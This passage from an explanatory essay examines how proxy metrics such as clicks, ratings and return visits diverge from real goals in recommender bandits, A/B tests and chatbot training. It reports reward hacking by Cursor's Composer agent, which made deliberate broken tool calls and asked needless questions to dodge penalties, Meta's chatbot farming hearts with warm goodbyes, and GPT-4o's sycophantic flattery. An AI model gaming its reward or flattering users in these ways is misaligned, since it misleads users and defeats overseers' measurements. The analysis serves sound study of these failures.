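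The reward can also be well chosen but badly recorded. Agarwal and colleagues simulated five such errors on a day of data from MSN, using a random 80% of it for training and the rest for testing. They introduced an error into the training data, trained a policy on that data, and compared the policy's estimated performance on the training and test data. With correct data, the two estimates were always within 5% of each other.

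| Error | How the researchers simulated it | Factor by which the estimates disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven reward delays | Clicks on the two most popular articles arrived before the others | 1.3 |
| Wrong probabilities | Another article replaced the chosen one on 10% of visits, but the log kept the old probability | 3.0 |
| Decision used as a feature | The context included which article the system had chosen | 8.7 |
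| Changed feature | Default values replaced 20% of browsing histories | 1.2 |
| Missing feature | Readers' demographic details were absent | 2.4 |

The first error was worse, at 1.7, for a learner with a constant learning rate. The researchers had encountered the other four errors in practice. Wrong probabilities, for example, can arise when editors override the bandit to feature breaking news. If the software chose an obscure article with probability 1% and an editor replaced it, the log may record the breaking story with that 1% probability. Inverse propensity scoring then counts each click on the story as 100 clicks.

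The same formula helps explain why the third error is so large. If the context includes which article the system chose, a policy can copy that choice. It then matches the log on every visit, so the formula counts every click and the estimate equals the sum of all the articles' click rates. For young readers on the site with sports and politics, that is 10% + 4% = 14%, although no policy can get more than 10% from them. With dozens of articles, the estimate can be many times too high. In live use, the policy has to choose before there is a choice to copy, so the apparent gain disappears.

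Correcting the log removes these measurement errors, but a Goodhart effect can happen even with a perfect log. In the clickbait example, the click rate would be 14% in both the training and test data, so the researchers' check would not reveal the problem. The two problems can also combine, because a learner that searches many policies for the highest estimate tends to find policies whose estimates are inflated by an error.

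### Exploration and updates

Exploration protects a site from an unlucky start, but it also helps the learner find flaws in the reward. With 20% exploration, clickbait fills the slot on one visit in ten. After about 6,400 visits, the site has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. At a thousand requests per second, that takes less than seven seconds, plus the wait for clicks.

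When exploratory showings of clickbait draw clicks, frequent updates lead the bandit to show more of it. On MSN's schedule, readers could be seeing mostly clickbait about 15 minutes after the first of those showings. Slower updates would give people more time to notice but would leave the policy more out of date.

### How writers respond

So far the list of articles has been fixed, but in practice writers can see what gets shown and write more of it. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this as a game in which each creator chooses how much to invest in quality and in tricks such as clickbait headlines. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less investment. Users like quality and dislike tricks, and they refuse any content that is worse for them than leaving the platform. The platform recommends to each user the acceptable item with the highest engagement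 score.

In this model, better content usually contains more tricks, because users put up with tricks only if the content is good enough to make up for them. The researchers found the same correlation in data from Twitter. They also show that users can end up worse off than they would with random recommendations. In the simplest case, where all users are alike and tricks are free, creators add tricks until users are barely willing to accept the content, which leaves users with no benefit over going elsewhere. With random recommendations, creators gain nothing from tricks, so users keep whatever benefit an article without tricks offers.

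Once creators had adapted, ranking by quality would sometimes also produce more engagement than ranking by engagement, although real platforms can't always observe quality. The model assumes that users can judge content before consuming it. Clickbait works partly because they can't, so real users may be less protected than those in the model.

### What happened at MSN

In MSN's A/B test, the click rate rose without the damage described in the clickbait example. Sessions per user and average session length held steady or improved. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that clicks were aligned with MSN's longer-term goals in this case. Target's bandit, which also learned only from clicks, raised the share of sessions that led to an order.

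This is evidence that clicks can be a good enough reward, since disappointed readers would probably have come back less often or left sooner. But two weeks is a short time for readers to lose trust in a site, and sessions measure engagement rather than satisfaction. MSN's editors also chose the articles, so the bandit probably had little clickbait to show, which makes the result less reassuring for a site where anybody can publish.

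### Training on accepted code

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses a similar loop to train language models on its users' responses. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version:

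| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The user accepts the suggestion | 0.75 |
| The user rejects the suggestion | −0.25 |
| The model shows nothing | 0 |

If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it has an expected reward of

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so the best policy shows a suggestion above that threshold and nothing below it. Engineers can set any other threshold $\tau$ by using rewards of $1-\tau$ and $-\tau$. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

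Cursor's training method needs data from the current version of the model, so the company keeps releasing new versions to users. Releasing a version and collecting data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$), and the gain was that users saw fewer unwanted ones. If users had accepted 30% of suggestions before, for instance, the number they rejected would have fallen by about 30%.

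Acceptance is probably a better proxy than a click on a headline, because users can read a suggestion before they accept it, but they may still accept code they later delete. When Cursor extended live training to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks, it also measured whether edits stayed in the code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that Cursor could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

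They also described two ways the model exploited its reward. Composer uses tools, for example to read files, and Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the share of responses with edits was falling.

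Both exploits work like the third row of the Tab reward, where showing nothing earns 0 and is better than a suggestion that users will probably reject. The engineers intended Tab to have this option but gave it to Composer by accident. The first exploit is also hard to classify as either a measurement error or a Goodhart effect, because discarding broken examples looks like harmless data cleaning and became a serious problem only once the model learned to produce them on purpose.

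Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such exploits more likely but also harder to get away with, because real users complain when they don't get what they need. This is plausible when users notice a failure and the reward records it. But Cursor caught the needless questions by monitoring how often the model edited code, which wasn't part of the reward. Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, also reports unexpected reward hacking in training without live users, on artificial tasks where automated tests supplied the reward.

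### Training a chatbot to get hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a Meta experiment that shows what happens as a proxy gets more weight. Meta trained a chatbot partly on the heart emojis that users can attach to its messages. It chose hearts because they predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of first-day feedback that was hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active then.

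The researchers trained a model to predict hearts and used its predictions as a reward for the chatbot, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live A/B test, users gave 9.7% more hearts when the hearts reward had a weight of 0.1 than when it had a weight of zero, and 28% more when it had a weight of 0.3. Helpfulness scores fell further as the weight increased, and safety scores fell at both weights.

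When the researchers optimized too strongly for the reward, the chatbot repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This fits causal Goodhart well, because users often give a heart when they end a conversation warmly, so a warm goodbye can earn hearts without making the conversation more useful. The reward model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request.

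### What better rewards cost the learner

The simplest remedy is a richer reward. The news site could count a click only if the reader stays for 30 seconds. Suppose that 90% of satisfied readers stay that long, and 20% of disappointed ones. The ordinary article then earns

$$0.10 \times (0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2) = 7.6\%,$$

and the clickbait earns 5.7%, so the bandit chooses the ordinary article. But if a clickbait writer can keep 40% of disappointed readers for 30 seconds, perhaps by putting the answer at the very end, clickbait wins again. AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2023) notes that richer rewards are also costly to build, because they rely on careful hand-tuning or extensive modeling of users.

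Testing a new reward can take little work, however. If the site has logged reading times along with its propensities, it can estimate from old data which articles each reward would favor, but not how writers would respond.

Another option is to wait for a result that is closer to the goal, such as whether the reader is still visiting two months later. Waiting slows the learner down. Researchers measure the cost as *regret*, the reward a learner loses compared with always choosing the best action. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay only adds a term to the regret if each action's rewards follow a fixed distribution. According to *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025), the best known guarantee in this case is roughly

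$$\sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_i} + K\sigma_{\max}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of visits, $K$ is the number of articles, $\Delta_i$ is how far article $i$ falls short of the best one, and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest number of rewards still outstanding at any time. The second term is the loss caused by delay. It doesn't grow with $T$, so it matters less the longer the site runs, but it can be enormous. At a thousand visits per second, a ten-minute wait leaves 600,000 rewards outstanding, and a sixty-day wait leaves about five billion. By then, a news site's articles would also be long out of date.

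Spotify found a way to avoid much of this wait when recommending podcasts. It wanted to maximize the number of days on which a user listens to a show in the 60 days after discovering it. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts this total from the days seen so far and updates the prediction as more data arrives. In simulations with 200 shows, one bandit learned only from whether users returned on the second day, and the gap between its results and those of the best choice kept growing. A bandit that waited for the full 60 days did about as badly until day 60. The bandit with the predictive model did almost as well as a hypothetical one that saw all 60 days of results immediately.

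Spotify also tested the predictive model in a live A/B test against a system that waited the full 60 days. With the model, each recommendation of a recently released show led to over 50% more listening days. Across all shows, the increase was 7%, while users discovered slightly fewer new podcasts per recommendation. The method depends on good historical data, and in simulation, a bandit without estimates from earlier shows did no better than one that waited. The predictions are also a proxy, and could become less accurate if podcasts began to compete for early listening. Rewarding a two-month outcome also gives a learner credit for any lasting changes it causes in users.

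A site can survey readers about their satisfaction directly, but few people answer. At 80% power, the news site needs to show each article about 1,050 times to detect that clickbait gets more clicks, and it needs about 31 survey answers on each to detect that the ordinary article satisfies more readers per visit. If 1% of the people who click also answer, the site must show the ordinary article about 31,000 times to collect 31 answers, roughly thirty times as many showings as the click comparison needs. The answers can also mislead. If satisfied readers were five times as likely to respond as disappointed ones, clickbait would again look slightly better.

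Because survey answers are scarce, Meta trains a model to predict them. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests. Only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's earlier rules identified as good matches were good matches, compared with 63.2% for the new model. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The model is still wrong about more than a third of the videos it identifies as good matches, and Meta only modestly boosts videos that the model rates highly. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) likewise reports that a survey-based score improved both engagement and retention on a social media platform.

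A site can also keep clicks as the reward and limit what the bandit may do. If clickbait can fill at most 20% of visits, the click rate falls from 14% to 10.8%, and the share of satisfied visits rises from 4.2% to 7.2%. This doesn't require surveying readers, but someone has to decide which articles count as clickbait. MSN's editors had similar control over their bandit.

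## How A/B test metrics come apart from what was wanted

An A/B test can mislead a company even when it uses the right decision metric, because the measured gain always includes some luck. If the metric is wrong, the product can get worse while its test results improve.

### Why winners look better than they are

Suppose the news site tests many small changes to its front page. A change with a true effect $\theta$ on clicks produces a measured effect

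$$x = \theta + e,$$

where $e$ is the error from chance differences between the two groups of readers. Suppose also that true effects follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation $\tau$, and that the errors follow one with standard deviation $s$, the test's standard error.

If the true effect and the measurement error have the same distribution, a change measured at +1.2% has a true effect of only +0.6% on average. The test measures only the sum of the two, so on average each accounts for half of the result.

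For other spreads, Bayes' rule makes the probability of a true effect $\theta$, given the measurement $x$, proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\theta^2}{2\tau^2}-\frac{(x-\theta)^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

This is another normal distribution, so its mean is also its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives $\theta/\tau^2 = (x-\theta)/s^2$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta \mid x] = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,x.$$

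Statisticians call this correction *shrinkage*. The tendency of selected results to overstate the true effect is called the *winner's curse*, and it is the regressional Goodhart effect applied to tests.

Statistically significant results are still subject to the winner's curse. Suppose the standard deviation of true effects and the standard error of the measurement are both 0.5%. A measured gain of 1.2% is then significant, at 2.4 standard errors from zero, but the average true effect of changes with that result is only +0.6%, and there is about a 4.5% chance that the change does harm. With four times as many readers, the standard error falls to 0.25%, and the average true effect for the same measurement rises to +0.96%.

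The overstatement builds up when a company adds its wins together. Of 100 such tests, about eight produce a significant win. Their measured gains total about 10.8%, while their true effects total about 5.4%. Lee and Shen (2018) studied this problem at Airbnb in *Winner's Curse*. According to *MUSE* (2025), they examined how adding up only the significant experiments inflates the estimate of total impact, and proposed estimators that correct for it. In *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse”*, a response to Airbnb's account, the statistician Andrew Gelman recommended a multilevel model, which estimates the spread of true effects from all the tests together. For example, if measured effects have a standard deviation of 0.71% and the standard error is 0.5%, the estimated standard deviation of true effects is $\tau = \sqrt{0.71^2 - 0.5^2} \approx 0.5\%$.

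*Overcoming the winner's curse*, an Amazon paper, proves that with the right values for the spread, the total corrected by shrinkage is right on average, even when the company launches only the features that measured well. But a normal distribution can describe the true effects poorly. For example, Bing's longer ad titles raised revenue by 12%, and shrinking this estimate to 6% would imply that chance had caused an error of 12 standard errors. Companies with a few very large successes need a distribution that allows for them.

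Shrinkage can also change which idea looks best. Suppose a small test with a standard error of 0.6% measures +1.2%, and a large one with a standard error of 0.25% measures +0.7%. Both results are significant. If $\tau$ is 0.5%, the estimates shrink to about 0.49% and 0.56%, so a team that can build only one of the changes should choose the second, despite its lower measurement.

Testing more versions makes the winner's curse worse. Microsoft once tested six designs for a search box on its real estate site, and the winner raised revenue by almost 10% (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012, *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*). If six designs were equally good, the one with the highest measured result would still come out, on average, 1.27 standard errors above their true value.

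*Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that the size of the winner's curse also depends on which click rate the company wants to estimate. Suppose two versions have true click rates of 8.0% and 7.5%, and the test measures them at 7.9% and 8.1%. The company ships the worse version and expects a click rate of 8.1%. That is 0.1 percentage points above the best available rate, but 0.6 points above the rate the site will actually get. Testing the winner again on new readers would avoid the bias, because the second test's results weren't used to choose it.

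### Checking the results every day

The usual 5% significance threshold assumes that the company checks the result once. If it checks repeatedly as the data comes in and stops at the first significant difference, a false positive becomes more likely. For a change with no effect, the probability of one is about 14% with five evenly spaced checks and 19% with ten. This is lower than the 40% for ten independent checks because each check includes the data from the ones before. A team that kept collecting data and checking it indefinitely would eventually find a significant difference in any test.

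Stopping early also inflates the measured effect. In the test of larger headlines, the true improvement was 0.2 percentage points, and the site needed 277,500 readers in each group to detect it. After 10,000 readers per group, a difference has to reach 0.73 points to be significant, so an editor who stopped the test there because the gain was significant would report at least 3.6 times the real gain.

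Early results can also look like a trend when users' behavior hasn't changed. Each point on a graph of cumulative results combines all the data so far, so if the first day is unlucky, later days dilute it and the line drifts toward the true effect. In a Microsoft test described by Kohavi and colleagues, the effect on a key metric rose for four days, and a straight line through the results would have turned positive by the sixth. The team might have wrongly concluded that users were starting to like the feature.

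A company can avoid the extra false positives that come from repeatedly checking a test by fixing its length in advance or by requiring a larger difference at each check. With five checks, a threshold of 2.41 standard errors keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. The company can also run *A/A tests*, in which both groups see the same version. Kohavi and colleagues recommend running these continuously. About 5% of them should show a significant difference, and a much higher share could mean a bug or a habit of stopping early.

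### Worse search results, more revenue

A large, accurate test can still favor the wrong outcome. In one Bing experiment, a bug gave some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's leaders had made its share of all searches and its revenue per search top long-term goals, so judged by those goals, the bug looked like a large improvement.

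Kohavi and colleagues explain that people who don't find what they want have to search again, and that ads look more relevant beside poor results. Over time, such users would move to a competitor. To find a better metric, the researchers split the number of queries in a month into three factors:

$$\text{queries} = \text{users} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}.$$

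The number of users in each group depends on how the company splits its traffic, so a test can't measure a change in it. Queries per session should usually go down, because a good search engine answers people quickly, although a fall can also mean that people gave up. Bing made sessions per user a key part of its decision metric because satisfied people come back. With the same number of users, a 10% rise in queries per session doesn't increase total queries if sessions per user fall by a little over 9%.

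Return visits take time to respond to a change, and running a test longer doesn't always help. For several of Bing's key metrics, the margin of error in the percentage effect did not shrink as the test went on.

In another Microsoft test, engineers added code that ran whenever someone clicked a search result. This slowed the page slightly, yet recorded clicks went up. Browsers often fail to report a click before they load the next page. The delay gave them more time to report the click, so recorded clicks could rise even if people didn't click more.

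### How people learn to ignore ads

Google's search advertising team studied the same conflict over months. People who see many poor ads learn to ignore them, while people who see good ones pay more attention. The team called the first effect *ads blindness*. A short test measures the extra revenue from showing more ads but misses most of this gradual change in attention.

A made-up example shows how a short test can mislead. Suppose extra ads immediately raise revenue by 5% but gradually make people less willing to click, with willingness down by $8\% \times (1-e^{-t/60})$ after $t$ days. On day 14, revenue is still 3.3% higher than it was before the extra ads. It falls below that original level after about 54 days and eventually levels off 3.4% lower.

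Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that running the test for longer is not enough, because the immediate effect of the ads varies with the season and with other changes to the system, which can hide the slower effect on users. They therefore added a *post-period*, in which both groups see the same ads again. In the example, people who had seen extra ads would now click 8% less than the others, and only their earlier experience could explain the difference.

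A post-period gives no results until the treatment ends, so the team ran a second experiment at the same time. One group of browsers got the new version every day. For the other group, Google picked browsers afresh each day from a large pool, and these had almost always seen the old version before. Both groups saw the new version on the day they were compared, so the difference between them measured the effect of long exposure on people's behavior. For ten system changes, willingness to click approached a new level along similar exponential curves.

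Most of these studies lasted about three months. The team used them to build a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements, chiefly ad relevance and the quality of the pages the ads lead to. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), the paper behind the post, reports that Google halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages as a result. According to Hohnhold and colleagues, this took two years and was good for both users and the business. The model is based on few data points because each one requires a whole study. It does not cover changes to the user interface, which the team found much harder to predict.

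A larger experiment at the music service Pandora measured the size of this error. Huang, Reiley and Riabov (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine levels of advertising for 21 months. The highest level had more than twice as many ads as the lowest. Listeners with more ads listened for fewer hours and on fewer days, and more of them had stopped listening by the final month. The effect was three times as large as a one-month test would have found.

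### What Twitter's users said they wanted

In Twitter's own A/B tests, people spent more time on the site with engagement-based ranking than with a chronological feed. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports a February 2023 audit of what users thought of the posts. Each of 806 people rated the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown them and the ten latest posts from accounts they followed. The posts appeared in random order, and participants didn't know which feed each came from.

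The table gives the differences between the algorithm's posts and the chronological ones, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political posts | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see posts like this, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see posts like this, political posts | −0.18 |

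Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices slightly more, so engagement had some use as a proxy for what they wanted. It failed for political posts, where the algorithm chose what people said they wanted less of. Readers reported more happiness from the algorithm's posts, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. The researchers had expected more happiness and less anger, because platforms test whether their rankings bring users back.

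Ranking the same posts by what people said they wanted would have reduced anger and partisanship, but almost entirely by removing posts from the other political side. Hostility toward that side would have stayed about the same. The audit also had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the feeds of 715 American X users in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They call engagement at best an indirect proxy for the values people say they hold.

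### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented recent failure of this kind is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that OpenAI released in April 2025. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within four days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update came about. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which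 had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before a release, OpenAI scores a model on standard tests, has experienced staff talk to it, checks its safety, and runs an A/B test on a small number of users. The A/B test measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of responses, and patterns of use. In this case, the model did well on the standard tests and users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it decided to launch based on the users' response.

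For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They reported that the company had made many candidate versions and sent a handful to A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the daily or weekly return rate had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team.

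The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. If the employees are right, OpenAI had no metric for sycophancy but did have staff who had noticed it, and it gave their judgment less weight than the metrics it had.

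OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. Users soon complained. One got an encouraging answer about opening a "soggy cereal cafe". On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it started a full rollback to the previous version, which took about a day.

That version, known as GG, was also too agreeable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "the last couple of" updates had this fault. But GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessor, and the company didn't want to lose those improvements. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine hospitalizations and three deaths. HH was live for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases, and the count doesn't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

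### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would block a launch over problems with a model's behavior even when A/B tests looked good, give more weight to its expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. In a later post about its goals for ChatGPT, OpenAI said it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving how it measures long-term usefulness.

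GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists less sycophancy among its improvements, and outside psychiatrists found the model better at recognizing mental health problems. That October, OpenAI released an update it had developed with more than 170 mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the update cut the share of unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%.

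Some users found GPT-5 cold. The same month, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with people, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI was therefore still under the pressure that had favored the HH version, although it now had tests that could count against a version like that.

In June 2026, 42 attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy, user retention and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states sued the company in October, and that many of their claims resemble those Meta had recently settled.

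### Testing what a model says

Designers can see everything that a new page layout will change, but an update to a language model can alter its response to any message, so nobody can inspect the whole change before release. A serious problem in a few conversations may also barely affect the average over all of them. Simon Willison's Weblog quotes a 2026 study by Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, that found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

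Rare harms are hard to detect even with a metric for them. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. To have an 80% chance of detecting a version that raised this share to 0.077%, a test would need about 2.3 million users in each group, far more than a small trial includes.

A model can also influence the person who rates it. Suppose people ask a chatbot about their business plans, and one plan in five is flawed. A candid version points out the flaws, while a flattering version praises every plan.

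| Type of plan | Share of conversations | Thumbs-up for candid version | Thumbs-up for flattering version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Flawed | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| All | 100% | 82% | 90% |

The flattering version wins by eight points, and the entire gain comes from conversations in which it gave bad advice. About 370 ratings for each version are enough to detect the difference, and a larger test would only make the company more confident in the wrong choice. A new layout may also get clicks that people regret, but users don't normally receive praise for their judgment just before they rate a layout.

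OpenAI's A/B test was also a weaker check because it used the same kind of evidence as the training. Thumbs-up ratings helped shape the model and then helped decide whether to release it. If people reward flattery, a sycophantic model does well in both training and the test. Expert testers were more useful here because they judged the responses by other standards.

Mistakes are also harder to reverse in a language model than on a website. A site can remove one button and keep the rest of a redesign, but a language model's skills and conversational style come from the same training. This is why OpenAI went back to a version that still had some of the fault.

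### Guardrails, holdouts and predicted outcomes

The right guardrail could have stopped both the Bing bug and the GPT-4o update. Tracking sessions per user protects a search engine against changes that make people search more by giving them worse results, and a sycophancy test protects a chatbot against changes that please users by flattering them. But companies can only set guardrails against harms they have thought of, and they tend to think of a harm only after it has happened once.

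Holdouts can reveal harm that nobody predicted, as long as the company measures the right outcome. They can also expose the winner's curse. In the earlier example, a company whose measured gains added up to 10.8% would find its holdout group only about 5.4% behind. Collis used Facebook's holdout group for a nine-year study of advertising, *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, although Facebook had not set up the experiment for this purpose.

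A company that can't wait that long can try to predict the long-term result with a *surrogate index*, which combines several early measurements $S$ into one prediction of a later outcome $Y$. Analysts use past data to estimate $h(s) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S=s]$, the average later outcome of people with early measurements $s$. They then estimate the long-term effect of a new version as the average of $h(S)$ in the group that got it minus the average in the control group.

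Suppose 60% of past visitors who came to a site on at least four of their first seven days were still active six months later, compared with 20% of the rest. If a new version raises the share of frequent early visitors from 30% to 33%, the index predicts that the share of users active after six months will rise by $0.03 \times (60 - 20) = 1.2$ percentage points.

The prediction is right only if the new version affects the later outcome entirely through the early measurements, and if the old relationship between those measurements and the outcome still holds. People who visit often because of nagging notifications may not become as loyal as people who visit often out of interest. Similarly, if Bing users who searched more had also tended to stay longer, an index based on searches would have predicted that Bing's bug would improve loyalty.

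Learning a *proxy metric* from past tests reduces this risk. Analysts compare the short-term and long-term effects of many earlier changes, then choose the short-term metrics that best predicted the long-term effects. Google's advertising model works this way. Because every data point is an experiment, the analysis shows what tends to happen when a company changes something. Comparing frequent users with occasional ones can lead to a different conclusion.

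Past tests can still show a false correlation between short-term and long-term effects. If one group happens to include more heavy users, it will have more clicks in the first week and more visits six months later, even if the change did nothing. Clicks and visits would therefore be correlated across many tests with no real effects. Measuring the short-term effect on one random half of the users and the long-term effect on the other half removes this correlation, but makes the estimates noisier.

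The evidence on how well early results predict later ones is mixed. Two-week and two-month decisions at Netflix agreed 95% of the time, but only about 10% of the company's ideas succeed, so a rule that rejected every idea might agree with the two-month decisions about 90% of the time. Pandora's threefold error and the fading effect of Pinterest's notification badges suggest that early measurements are least reliable when people take time to adjust to a change or tire of it. Spotify's podcast model did better by predicting a specific outcome from the same person's early listening.

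The Twitter audit cites a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that surveying people about individual posts and using their ratings can improve retention.

### What a longer-term metric rewards

A test with a longer-term metric also rewards versions for changing their users, as does any outer loop that counts later visits. Google wanted this effect because people had learned to ignore its ads, and once the company counted that loss, showing fewer ads became the better business decision. The same method also gives a version credit if people learn to depend on it, whether their months of daily visits reflect a useful habit or a compulsive one.

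*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first response to the GPT-4o problem, promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when flattery pleases people for a day and disappoints them later, but it might not when people keep enjoying it. Daily return visits already reflect a longer period than a thumbs-up does, and HH had done well on those too.

OpenAI treats return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 people, and those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study shows that more use is a poor guide to whether someone is doing well, though it doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, since people who are already lonely may use the chatbot more.

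Google's comparison of long-exposed and newly exposed users partly solves this problem, because it separates the immediate effect of a change from the effect of using it for a long time. A chatbot company could run the same comparison and have people review any version whose gains come mostly from long exposure. If return visits were 3% higher among people who had used a version for months than among people who had just received it, the reviewers would know that the version had changed its users. They would still have to find out from those users whether they had come to trust it for good reasons or had stopped asking anyone else.
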